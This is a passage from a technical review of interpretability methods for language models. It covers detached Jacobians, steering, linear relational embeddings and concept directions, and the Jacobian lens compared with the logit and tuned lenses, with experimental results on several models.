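This agreement is mainly a check on the code. With the three substitutions and no added constants in the layers, the equation has to hold however a model represents concepts. A large error would mean that some nonlinear step had kept its ordinary derivative or that a layer had an added constant.

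Computing the full set of matrices for an eight-token prompt takes about 10 seconds on Llama 3.2 3B. For longer prompts, Golden uses Lanczos iteration, which finds the leading singular vectors by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the matrix, without forming the full matrix. On Gemma 3 4B, this gave the top 16 singular vectors per token for prompts of up to 100 tokens. With only the top vector per token, Golden reached more than 400 tokens on a GPU with 80 GB of memory.

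### What the singular vectors decode to

Golden maps both the input and output singular vectors of a detached Jacobian to tokens. The unembedding matrix converts an output singular vector into token scores, as it would a hidden state. There is no such matrix for input singular vectors, so Golden looks for the tokens whose input embeddings are closest to them in direction.

Given the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading output vectors decode to tokens that could come next, including "most" and "first". The input vectors decode to variants of words in the prompt, such as "bridge", "Marin" and "is", and to other tokens with no clear connection to the prompt.

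Golden also followed the output vectors through the layers of Qwen 3 14B, which predicts "only" for the same prompt. In early layers the decoded tokens are unintelligible. By layer 25 the top vector for the token "bridge" gives "bridge", "bridges" and "gateway", and the top vector for "out" gives tokens such as "exit", "fastest" and "highway". By layer 33 the top vectors for both "The" and "out" begin with "only". The second vector for "bridge" contains "coast" and "beach", and the second vector for "out" contains "span", "deck" and "platform". Other vectors are harder to explain. Golden describes the place names in the last layers as locations with notable bridges, but a few layers earlier the third vector for "out" gives "Saddam", "Mosul" and "Kuwait".

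Golden then compared Llama 3.2 3B with Qwen 3 4B on 100 short phrases. For 21 phrases, both models' top vectors contained similar common continuations, such as "the" and "a" after "To see". For 38, Qwen's later vectors contained related words in other languages, mostly Chinese. For "The broken", they included the Chinese words for "vase", "bicycle" and "window". Golden takes this as evidence that Qwen uses one set of concepts across languages. The counts depend on Golden's own categories.

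### Stable rank and depth

The singular values fall off steeply. Over the 100 phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B, so one direction accounts for about 94 and 99 per cent of the sum of squared singular values, respectively. Golden also measured the map from the input embeddings to each successive layer in Llama 3.2 3B and found that its stable rank falls steadily with depth. The stable rank of each layer's own map instead has a large peak near the end of the model.

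Some of the fall in stable rank may come from multiplying the layers' matrices together, even if no individual layer becomes simpler. Suppose that every layer applied the same matrix, stretching one direction by 2 and leaving another unchanged. Each layer would have a stable rank of 1.25. After ten layers, the gains would be 1,024 and 1, and the stable rank of the product would be almost exactly 1.

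Golden concludes from the low rank that a few singular vectors can approximate the whole forward computation, but whether they can also depends on the input. Each direction contributes to the output its singular value times the amount of that direction in the token's embedding. For example, a matrix with singular values of 10 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.01. If an embedding contains 0.05 of the first input direction and 1 of the second, the first contributes 0.5 and the second contributes 1, so dropping the second would lose most of the output. Rebuilding the output from the top few singular vectors and measuring the error would test the claim.

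### The steering pilot

Golden also used the matrices to change what a model writes. The method takes a steering phrase, "The Golden Gate", for which the model predicts "Bridge", and computes the detached Jacobian from the input embeddings to a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. It then multiplies this matrix by the embeddings of a new prompt and mixes the result into the new prompt's hidden state h at that layer:

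h′ = λh + (1 − λ) J⁺(steering phrase) · x(new prompt)

The remaining layers run as usual. Golden reports one example for each of three models and calls them pilot results. Qwen 3 8B continued "Here is a painting of the" with fluent sentences about the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Llama 3.1 8B continued a sentence about a trip to Arizona, keeping the Grand Canyon but adding a hike on a "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" trail. Gemma 3 12B continued a prompt about a visit to New York with a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge".

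Three examples without a comparison are not enough to support Golden's claim that this success validates the detached Jacobian as a carrier of real semantic content. Mixing in the hidden state of "The Golden Gate" directly, with no matrix, would be an obvious comparison, and the two procedures may be similar. Llama models put the same marker at the start of every prompt, so the marker's embedding is identical in both prompts. Multiplying that embedding by the matrix computed for it on the steering phrase gives exactly what the marker contributed to that phrase's hidden state. Golden found that the first token's matrix has the largest singular values, so much of the steering term could be a vector that does not depend on the new prompt.

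### Many matrices give the same output

For any function and any non-zero input x, some matrix maps x to the output y. One such matrix is yxᵀ/‖x‖², and adding any matrix that maps x to zero gives another. For an eight-token prompt in Llama 3.2 3B, the detached Jacobian has about 75 million entries, but requiring it to reproduce the output gives only 3,072 equations.

The simple matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² is also a benchmark for the other findings. Its stable rank is exactly 1. Its output vector is the direction of y, which decodes to the model's own top predictions, and its input vector is the embedding of the token, which decodes to that token. With several tokens, giving each a share of y produces the same result. A matrix that contains nothing about how the model works would therefore still have low stable rank, candidate answers on the output side and prompt words on the input side. The evidence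 that Golden's matrices contain more has to come from the later singular vectors, such as "span" and "deck", and from the maps for intermediate layers.

Golden builds the detached Jacobian from the model's own weights and from the gates and attention patterns that the model computed for the prompt, and it has to be right at every layer and block. The simple matrix meets none of these conditions. The conditions greatly narrow the choice of matrix but don't fully determine it, because the method also has to choose which factor of each product to hold constant.

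A SwiGLU unit has more than one exact linear map at a given input. With input h, the unit computes S(g·h) × (u·h), where S is the Swish function and g and u are rows of two weight matrices. Golden holds S(g·h) constant, which leaves a map that reads the input along u. Holding u·h and the sigmoid inside S constant instead would leave a map that reads the input along g. Both maps, and any average of the two, give exactly the same output at h. But they read the input along different directions, and a researcher would use those directions to infer which concept the unit responds to.

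How to divide a product between its factors is an older question in work on scoring inputs. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes one rule that gives all the credit to one factor, which is equivalent to holding the other constant, and another that gives half to each. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the second rule gives different credits depending on where the brackets are placed. For y = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4 and output 24, computing (x₁x₂)x₃ gives the inputs credits of 6, 6 and 12, while computing x₁(x₂x₃) gives 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24 with either bracketing.

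The detached Jacobian depends on how a function is written as well as on what it computes, so two programs that compute the same function can have different detached Jacobians even though their ordinary Jacobians are the same.

Experiments give some support for holding attention constant, though they concern scores for inputs, not concept directions. You et al. compared two scoring methods on film reviews using BERT, an older language model. The scores that treated attention as constant agreed better with the effect of removing an input, especially in the middle and late layers. Passing credit through the attention weights could work better in earlier layers, and the method that does this also does better on tests that insert or delete inputs in order of importance. In image models, *HiLRP* (2026) reports that constant attention preserved 0.82 of the total credit, compared with 0.29 for a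 method that passes credit through the softmax. However, the softmax method was better at locating the relevant part of the image on one of the models.

### What the constant factors leave out

Golden's method freezes the attention weights and the gates, so the detached Jacobian includes the content a token supplies but not the token's influence on those weights and gates. Ali and colleagues point out that the queries receive a score of exactly zero when the attention pattern is held constant.

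Suppose the output is sigmoid(q) × v, with q = 4 and v = 3. The sigmoid of 4 is 0.982, so the output is 2.95. The detached map multiplies v by 0.982 and q by 0, which reproduces the output exactly. If q changes to −4, the true output falls to 0.05, but the detached map still gives 2.95. In the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the last word supplies the queries that determine which earlier words the model draws on at that position. The detached Jacobian for the last word includes the content that word passes on, but not its effect on this selection.

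According to Arras and colleagues, methods that hold factors constant can divide up the actual value of an output, while derivatives can only describe how that value would change. A researcher can use the detached Jacobian to account for a prediction the model has already made. Predicting the effect of replacing a word, or of adding a concept direction to a hidden state, also requires the resulting changes in attention and gates, which the ordinary Jacobian includes to first order.

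### One prompt at a time

Golden states that the map holds only for its own prompt, so each new prompt needs a new set of matrices. The detached Jacobian will be "extremely different" a short distance away in the space of input embeddings, because the function curves strongly there. The denoisers were linear throughout a region around each image, whereas the language models have a linear equivalent only at the point itself.

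Golden replies that this matters less for a language model than for other networks. The inputs are tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the model only receives a discrete set of embeddings, and there is no obvious reason to explore the space between them. This is a good answer if the goal is to reproduce outputs, since nobody needs the map at a point that no token occupies.

The fact that tokens are discrete is a weaker answer for concept directions. Replacing a single token is a large step in embedding space, and a direction for "bridge" is of little use if it holds for only one sentence. The steering pilot multiplies the matrix from one prompt by the embeddings of another, where the map is no longer exact. Steering also moves a hidden state to a point that might not be reachable from any prompt, so the discreteness of tokens doesn't help there.

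## Concept directions from facts and relations

Golden's matrices are exact, but each applies to only one prompt. Hernandez and colleagues instead use an approximate map that covers all facts sharing a relation. They write each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Miles Davis, "plays the instrument" and trumpet. Their linear relational embedding (LRE) consists of one matrix and one offset per relation. Multiplying a subject's hidden state by the matrix and adding the offset gives an estimate of the model's last hidden state, which the unembedding matrix turns into a prediction of the object.

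The name "linear relational embedding" comes from Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton, who around 2000 proposed representing concepts as vectors and relations as matrices that act on them. Hernandez and colleagues compute the matrix from the model's derivatives instead of training it. Inverting the matrix gives concept directions, such as one for "located in England".

### Building the map

The method has five steps:

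1. Write a prompt that calls for the object, such as "Miles Davis plays the".
2. Take the hidden state s at the subject's last token ("Davis") at a chosen layer.
3. Take the last hidden state at the end of the prompt, F(s), from which the model predicts "trumpet".
4. Compute the Jacobian J of F at s, and the offset F(s) − Js.
5. Repeat this for eight subjects of the same relation, and average the eight Jacobians to get W and the eight offsets to get b.

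Each prompt starts with the other seven facts as examples, so that the model is more likely to answer with an instrument than with another plausible word.

The averaging assumes that F(s) = Ws + b + ε(s), where the error ε and its derivative both average to zero over the subjects. The average Jacobian is then W and the average offset is b. If the model computed each musician's instrument in a different way, the eight Jacobians would have little in common, and their average would not work for a ninth musician.

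### The scaling constant

To find out how far the averaged matrix understates a change in the output, Hernandez and colleagues took pairs of subjects and added up the true Jacobian along the straight line between their hidden states, which gives the true change in the output. They then divided this by the change that W predicts. The ratio was about 2.5 for the sport that an athlete plays, 3.1 for the category that an object belongs to, 4.2 for capital cities and 4.3 for guessing a birthplace from a name. Their scaling constant, β, is meant to make up for this:

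LRE(s) = βWs + b

Rohweder and colleagues rearrange the formula to show why this changes the predicted object and not just the size of the output. With a slightly different offset, the LRE becomes

LRE(s) = average of F(sᵢ) + β × average of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

where s₁, s₂, … are the subjects used to build the map. The first term, which they call the anchor, is the same for every new subject. Only the second term depends on s. If β is too small, the anchor dominates and the map gives nearly the same object for everyone. Their offset differs from the original one by a vector that is constant within each relation, because Hernandez and colleagues scale Ws but leave b alone.

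### Faithfulness and causality

Hernandez and colleagues test an LRE in two ways, always on subjects that they did not use to build it.

**Faithfulness** is the share of subjects for which the LRE's top token matches the full model's. It can differ from factual accuracy, but the researchers test only facts that the model gets right, so the two are equal in their results.

**Causality** measures whether the inverted map can change the model's answer. Suppose the model says that Miles Davis plays the trumpet and Cat Stevens plays the guitar, with last hidden states o and o′. The researchers compute

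Δs = W⁺(o′ − o)

where W⁺ is a low-rank pseudoinverse. They add Δs to the hidden state of "Davis" at one layer and let the model finish the prompt. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the top prediction. Inverting βW would mean dividing Δs by β, but the edits worked better at the larger size, so the researchers leave out the division.

Causality also tests whether the model uses the information the LRE picks up, because the model's own remaining layers run on the edited state.

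### Results on GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B

The data set has about 11,000 facts and 47 relations, of which 26 are factual, eight involve common sense (such as the colour of a fruit), six are linguistic (such as past tenses) and seven are social biases (such as the gender that people associate with an occupation). The main results are for GPT-J, a model from 2021 with 6 billion weights, which got about half of the facts right. The researchers repeated each measurement 24 times with different random sets of eight examples.

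Faithfulness on GPT-J was over 60 per cent for 48 per cent of the relations. Average faithfulness was 43 per cent with β = 1 and 59 per cent with β = 2.25, the value chosen for GPT-J. Average causality was 81 per cent. The table gives the results for some of the relations, in per cent, alongside those that Rohweder and colleagues got for OLMo 3 7B, a model from 2025.

| Relation | GPT-J faithfulness | GPT-J causality | OLMo 3 7B faithfulness |
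|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 88 | 99 | 88 |
| Athlete to sport | 76 | 94 | 95 |
| Person to native language | 65 | 87 | 92 |
| Country to currency | 58 | 98 | 40 |
| Star to constellation | 41 | 27 | 47 |
| Landmark to country | 36 | 68 | 80 |
| Company to headquarters | 21 | 49 | 54 |
| Person to father | 7 | 28 | 7 |
| Company to CEO | 6 | 31 | 5 |

GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched more than 6 per cent of its answers, whichever layer or examples the researchers chose. They conclude that the model uses a non-linear process for such facts. The linear methods tend to do worst on relations whose objects are names of people or companies, and the researchers suggest that there may be too many of these names for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

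Hernandez and colleagues compared the LRE with simpler maps. One decodes the subject's hidden state directly, as the logit lens does. Another only adds the average difference between object and subject states. A third fits a linear regression to the same eight examples. The LRE was the most faithful in all four categories of relation. The regression is at a disadvantage because eight pairs of vectors provide very little information about a matrix with almost 17 million entries, whereas each Jacobian contains the model's response to a small change in every input direction.

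The best possible edit for causality replaces the whole hidden state of "Davis" with that of "Stevens". For the relations the researchers plotted, the LRE edit did about as well at each layer. Two cruder edits, which insert the last hidden state o′ or the unembedding row for "guitar" at the subject's position, gave different results, so the LRE edit isn't just writing the answer into the prompt. The text stays fluent after the edit in the examples they print. In one, GPT-J continued "Siri was created by" with "Google" and went on to mention Google Maps.

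Causality was higher than faithfulness for almost every relation. The edit is an easier test in one respect, because the model's later layers still process the edited state and can make up for some errors in Δs. For company CEOs, the edit worked 31 per cent of the time, although the map matched only 6 per cent of answers. The two measures had a correlation of 0.84 across relations. The researchers chose β to maximize this correlation, but it was at least 0.80 for a wide range of β values.

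The choice of layer matters a lot. For the sport that an athlete plays, faithfulness on GPT-J was good from layer 7 to layer 17 and then collapsed. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that late layers drop information about the subject to make room for predicting the next word ("plays" in "Lionel Messi plays the sport of"). Consistent with this, faithfulness kept rising in the late layers when they removed the words for the relation, so that "basketball" or "tennis" directly followed the athlete's name in the examples.

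The wording of the prompt matters much less. Four ways of asking for a capital city gave faithfulness between 84 and 87 per cent. Someone still has to write a template for each relation and supply the examples. Performance mostly levelled off after five examples, but the researchers used eight, the most that would fit on their graphics card.

### The attribute lens

An LRE can be applied to any hidden state, not just one at the end of a subject. Hernandez and colleagues call this the attribute lens. It shows the most likely object for a chosen relation, whereas the logit lens shows which word might come next. On the prompt "Bill Bradley was a", the lens for sports gave basketball and the lens for universities gave Princeton, both correct for the former senator.

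They also used the lens on prompts that lead GPT-J to repeat a falsehood. Some of these prompts state twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then start the sentence a third time. Others state it once and add an instruction to repeat it exactly. There were 11,891 prompts of each kind, all about facts the model gets right without the distraction. With the repeated falsehood, the model's top prediction was correct 2 per cent of the time, but the lens, applied to the last mention of the subject, was correct 54 per cent of the time. With the instruction, the figures were 3 and 63 per cent. The correct object was among the lens's top three predictions in 71 and 78 per cent of cases, respectively. The subject's hidden state therefore often still contains the information that leads to the correct object, even when the model outputs the false one.

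### Newer models

The pattern of strong and weak relations is largely the same in OLMo 3 7B, where faithfulness ranged from 5 per cent for company CEOs to 100 per cent for the language of a country. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β for each relation using the same subjects they scored on.

They also found that the LRE does worse on less familiar subjects. They tested 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The model knew both cities for all 22, but the LRE for capitals gave the right answer for only 12. It was right for seven of the nine countries from the original data set and five of the 13 they added, which appear less often in text. Some of its wrong answers were cities strongly associated with the country, such as Paris for Morocco and Geneva for Switzerland.

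Christ and colleagues tested whether a relation's map is specific to that relation. They trained maps of the same form, instead of computing them from Jacobians, and applied each one to the subjects of all the other relations. The maps that give the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personality trait were interchangeable, with around 65 per cent accuracy in any combination. The researchers found similar groups for countries and antonyms, and the same groups appeared in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B. They conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as a country or a gender, that many relations share.

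Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tried LREs on whole sentences instead of names. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B for a sentence's language, its tense, whether it was subjective and whether it was true. They also trained a linear probe to reproduce the model's answer probabilities from the hidden state of the sentence alone. The LRE came close to the probe only for truth. In two of the other cases it gave the same few answers nearly every time, such as "Arabic" and "Swahili" for Gemma's language question. Because the probe found a linear map for several of these properties, an LRE's failure does not prove that a model encodes a relation non-linearly.

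This comparison is a little unfair to the LRE, which had five examples and a different prompt, while the probe had thousands of sentences. The LRE might also have done better with a larger β, since the best value for three of the four properties on Llama was 5, the largest that the researchers tried. But the LRE is slow as well as sensitive to settings like β. It took about 30 minutes for one relation at one layer, compared with about 40 minutes for the probe at every layer.

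Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also fitted maps by regression in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, and their measure of fit agreed closely with faithfulness. When they asked four models about invented people, stars and companies, the models were more likely to make up an answer instead of declining if the relation was linear.

### What the matrix and the offset contribute

In an LRE, the matrix acts on the subject and the offset is the same for every subject. Rohweder and colleagues tested what each part does by combining the offset for capital cities with the matrix for largest cities. The mixed map still produced 12 of the 22 capitals, as many as the original, while the offset alone produced none. For these two relations, the offset specifies the kind of answer, and the matrix supplies information about the country that either relation can use.

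Some relations hardly need the offset. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, adapted a test set of word analogies to GPT-J and compared the full LRE with the average Jacobian alone:

| Method | Formula | 14 relations between word forms | Other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LRE | βWs + b | 95% | 61% |
| Matrix only | Ws | 90% | 40% |

The relations between word forms include plurals ("society" to "societies") and nouns made from adjectives or verbs ("happy" to "happiness"). The others concern meanings and general knowledge. Adding a fixed vector to the subject's hidden state, without a matrix, failed on word forms but worked fairly well on many of the other relations. The matrix-only map needs no β because the final normalization removes any change in length.

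Llama 7B gave similar results in other languages. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone scored 56 per cent and the full LRE scored 68 per cent. For the typical colour of an object, the matrix alone scored 19 per cent, the full LRE scored 70 per cent, and adding the offset to the subject's state without the matrix scored 45 per cent.

The result for word forms may come partly from copying the subject. "Happiness" shares most of its letters with "happy", and a long word often begins with the same token as its stem. Predicting only the stem counts as a match if the model also starts its answer with that token. For nouns ending in "-ness", the matrix's top prediction was the full noun in seven cases and only the stem in 35. But for plurals, it was the full form in 42 cases and never just the stem. Xia and Kalita did not compare the matrix with a baseline that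 repeats the subject, and they did not test whether editing with it changes the model's output.

### The first-token problem

Faithfulness compares only the first token of the answer, and many objects have several tokens. In the original data set, the first token uniquely identifies the object in 93 per cent of cases on average, but in only 54 per cent for universities and 40 per cent for people's mothers. OLMo's first token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people in the university relation, so for those people an LRE can match the model without any information about which university they attended.

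Rohweder and colleagues found an even more misleading result for the birth years and election years of US presidents, where faithfulness was initially 100 per cent. OLMo's tokenizer puts a separate space token before a number, so the map and the model were both just predicting a space. After the researchers moved the space into the prompt, faithfulness fell to 74 and 79 per cent.

### From a map to a concept direction

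*Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Chanin, Hunter and Camburu, 2023) turned LREs into concept directions. A linear relational concept, or LRC, is a direction in the space of the subjects' hidden states that represents a relation together with one of its objects, such as "located in the country: England". The hidden state for "York" should have a large inner product with this direction, unlike the hidden state for "Shanghai".

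They first build an LRE for the relation from 20 prompts about different countries, without β. They then run it backwards from the object to the subject. If o is the hidden state for the object "England", the LRC is

v = average of W⁺(o − b)

over the training prompts about England, scaled to length 1. (The Jacobian lens, by contrast, gets its directions from a transposed matrix.)

Chanin and colleagues don't need to decode the map's output into a token, so they can avoid the first-token problem by averaging the hidden states at all of the object's tokens. For "Costa Rica", the average covers both words. They take these states from a middle or late layer instead of the last one. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, they use layer 17 for the subject and layer 21 for the object.

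### Why the rank of the inverse matters

Suppose that hidden states have three coordinates and that W multiplies them by 4, 2 and 0.1. After subtracting the offset, the object state for France is (4, 2, 0.3) and the one for England is (4, −2, −0.2). The model barely uses the third coordinate for this relation, so the 0.3 and −0.2 could be accidents of the training prompts. Inverting W divides the coordinates by 4, 2 and 0.1, while a lower-rank inverse sets the weakest coordinates to zero instead of dividing them.

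A French city might have the hidden state (1, 1, −1), whose third coordinate is negative for a reason unrelated to countries. The table shows this state's inner product with each direction, after scaling the directions to length 1.

| Rank | Direction for France | Direction for England | Score for France | Score for England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | 1.41 | 0.00 |
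| 3 | (1, 1, 3) | (1, −1, −2) | −0.30 | 0.82 |

At rank 1, the directions are identical, so they don't distinguish the countries. At rank 2, the city is correctly classified as French. At full rank, dividing by 0.1 makes the accidental differences the largest part of both directions, and the city is misclassified as English.

Real models behave similarly. On Llama 2 7B, accuracy and causality both peaked at a rank of about 200 out of 4,096, which discards more than 95 per cent of the directions. Hernandez and colleagues found that the causality of their edits on GPT-J increased until a rank of about 256 and then fell.

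### How well the directions work

Chanin and colleagues used the same data set as Hernandez and colleagues but removed one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, because an LRC needs at least one training subject for its object and these relations would leave none for testing. They split the remaining facts in half for training and testing, repeated this five times and compared LRCs with two other kinds of direction. One comes from a support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier, trained on the hidden states. The other is the average hidden state of the training subjects for each object.

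To measure accuracy, the researchers predict the object whose direction has the largest inner product with the subject's hidden state. To measure causality, they subtract the original object's direction and add a new object's direction at every layer, then check whether the new object becomes more probable than the original. This test is easier to pass than the one by Hernandez and colleagues, which requires the new object to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary, so the causality scores from the two tests are not comparable.

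| Method | Llama 2 7B accuracy | Llama 2 7B causality | GPT-J accuracy | GPT-J causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRC | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| LRC with first token and last layer | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| SVM | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Average hidden state | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

LRCs had higher causality than the SVM, and the difference was statistically significant in all five splits on both models. Their advantage in accuracy was significant on Llama 2 but not on GPT-J, where the SVM was ahead in two of the five splits when every fact counted equally. The evidence is therefore stronger for LRCs as a way to change a model's answers than as classifiers. The average hidden state is also a weak baseline, because it includes everything that the subjects of a relation have in common. A difference of means would remove much of this, but the researchers did not test one.

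Using a middle or late layer for the object improved accuracy much more than causality. The benefit was largest for objects with several tokens, which appeared in about 28 per cent of the test facts for Llama 2 and about 2 per cent for GPT-J.

The researchers were puzzled that, when they built the LRE from a single prompt, the "France" direction worked much better if the prompt was about a city in another country (accuracy 0.69) than if it was about a city in France (0.31). The algebra suggests a possible reason. With one prompt, the offset is b = o − Ws. If the same prompt also supplies the object state o, then o − b = Ws, and applying the low-rank inverse gives back the city's hidden state s, minus the directions that the inverse drops. If the prompt were about Lyon, the result would represent Lyon more than France.

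### Tuning and other limits

LRE scores depend on settings that researchers choose by trying many values. Hernandez and colleagues searched for the best layer and rank for each relation. On GPT-J, the chosen layer ranged from the input embedding to layer 11, and the rank from 17 to 243. Chanin and colleagues used the same layers and rank for every relation, which makes their method easier to apply to a new relation. But on Llama 2, accuracy rose up to layer 19, while causality was highest at the earliest layers they tried, so no single subject layer was best for both.

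LRCs also need at least one training example for each object. The method assumes that each subject has only one object, but a film can have several genres. It also assumes that the information is present at the subject's last token. Some facts may only enter the computation later, when attention heads write them directly to the position where the model answers.

A model may answer correctly even if its hidden state doesn't contain the fact. GPT-J correctly completes "Sam Eastwood's father is named" with "Clint Eastwood", but it gives the same answer for almost any invented person called Eastwood. Chanin and colleagues expect their method would work better if such guesses were filtered out, but they had no reliable way to do this.

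## The Jacobian lens and its direction for every vocabulary token

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, gives a direction for every vocabulary token without requiring examples. Chanin and colleagues derive concept directions from relation maps, but only for objects that have supplied examples.

### Averaging the Jacobian

Let hₜ be the hidden state at a chosen layer and position t, and let zₛ be the last hidden state at position s, before the final normalization. The lens uses the average Jacobian from one to the other:

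J̄ = average of ∂zₛ/∂hₜ over prompts, source positions t, and target positions s ≥ t

The Anthropic researchers averaged Jacobians over a thousand 128-token passages of text similar to what models train on. They did this because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how it uses that word in one particular text. However, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the average may not behave like any of the individual Jacobians.

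To read a hidden state h, the lens multiplies it by J̄ and then applies the model's own closing steps, where W is the unembedding matrix:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J̄h))

One matrix therefore takes the place of all the layers between the hidden state h and the end of the model. Sorting the resulting scores gives a list of words that h, on average across contexts, makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text.

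The formula has no offset, unlike the relation maps of Hernandez and colleagues. J̄h is therefore only the part of the first-order approximation that depends on h, not a prediction of the last hidden state.

### From the matrix to token directions

Let w be a token's row in the unembedding matrix. Leaving normalization aside for a moment, the lens gives the token the score w · (J̄h). Moving the matrix to the other side of the inner product gives

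w · (J̄h) = (J̄ᵀw) · h

The vector d = J̄ᵀw is the token's J-lens vector, and its inner product with a hidden state is the token's score. LLaMA-2 7B would have 32,000 of these vectors in a 4,096-dimensional space, so they cannot all be orthogonal to each other.

The J-lens vector is also the direction in which a small change to the hidden state raises the token's score fastest on average. For one prompt and one pair of positions with Jacobian J, adding a small vector δ to h changes the score by about w · (Jδ). Averaged over all prompts and pairs, the change is about w · (J̄δ), which equals d · δ. For a given length of δ, this is largest when δ points along d.

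The argument depends only on the average Jacobian, so it holds even if the individual Jacobians differ widely. On a particular prompt, however, adding d may do little or even lower the score.

Researchers often add a vector at every position of a prompt instead of just one. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, show that the token's score summed over all positions still rises, to first order, in proportion to d · δ when the same δ is added at every position.

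### Handling the final normalization

Many recent models end with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, r(z), and then multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain. If g is the vector of gains and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, the lens score of a token is

w · (g ⊙ J̄h) / r(J̄h) = [J̄ᵀ(g ⊙ w)] · h / r(J̄h)

The denominator is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but the gains do because they are part of each token's direction. Murphy and Brostow, and Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, therefore multiply the gains into the unembedding row before applying J̄ᵀ, which gives d = J̄ᵀ(g ⊙ w). *J-Comm* (2026), a method for passing information between language-model agents, uses the same vector scaled to length 1. The Anthropic researchers define the vectors as the rows of WJ̄, which point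 in the same direction as d only if all the gains are equal or W already includes them.

Older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the entries before dividing. Murphy and Brostow fold this subtraction into the unembedding row too. LayerNorm can also add a term to each token's score that does not depend on the hidden state, and the J-lens vector omits it.

The denominator still matters when comparing hidden states. A token can have a larger inner product at one position than at another but a lower normalized score, because J̄h is longer there.

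### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The earlier logit lens, introduced in a 2020 post by nostalgebraist, skips the remaining layers, which amounts to replacing J̄ with the identity matrix. Each token's direction is then its unembedding row. This works fairly well in late layers, because few updates to the residual stream remain.

Earlier layers are harder to read because a model may represent the same feature differently at different depths. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls this representational drift and reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT Neo. The tuned lens corrects for drift by training a matrix A and an offset b at each layer to match the readout to the model's final output as closely as possible.

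| Lens | What it passes to the final normalization | Where the map comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | h | No map |
| Tuned lens | Ah + b | Training to match the model's output |
| Jacobian lens | J̄h | Averaged derivatives |

*J-Space* compares the logit and Jacobian lenses on the 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24, before body parts such as "legs" and "claws" replace it. The word "spider" is neither in the prompt nor the next word, but the model needs the concept to get from webs to a number of legs.

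The Anthropic researchers tested the three lenses on six sets of prompts that require an unstated intermediate concept like this one, and measured how high the concept ranked in the readouts. The Jacobian lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two-step factual questions and on passages that hint at a concept, but large on the other four, which included misspelled words and rhyming couplets.

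The tuned lens did worst because it tends to skip to the answer. When the model is asked for the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increases, whereas the tuned lens shows "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the model. In the early layers, the tuned lens's advantage in predicting the output comes almost entirely from the offset b, which is the same for every hidden state. Without the offset, its readouts there are nearly identical to those of the logit lens.

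*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, attributes the difference to what each method measures. A fitted map learns what usually appears at the end of the model when a concept is present earlier, including anything later layers compute from that concept. A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to trigger this further computation. Averaging over a thousand passages probably helps as well, since few of them require any particular inference, such as how many legs a spider has.

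The tradeoff is that the Jacobian lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token, behind even the logit lens in most layers. The Anthropic researchers consider this a strength, but a test based on next-token accuracy would favour the other lenses.

The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens may also depend on the model. *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens did better at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium, and that more data and further tuning did not change the result. Both models are old and small, whereas the reviewer replicated the core claims on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6. The Anthropic researchers, who worked mainly with large Claude models, say they do not know how well their findings carry over to small models.

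### A modified backward pass for early layers

In roughly the first third of a model, the readouts of the Jacobian lens are mostly noise. *R-Lens Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers* traces some of this noise to errors that build up as the backward pass crosses many layers. The R-lens keeps the averaging and the unembedding but changes the derivatives in three ways:

- It holds the denominator of each normalization constant.
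- It holds the nonlinear factor of each activation function constant.
- Where a feed-forward block multiplies two branches together, it gives half of the credit to each.

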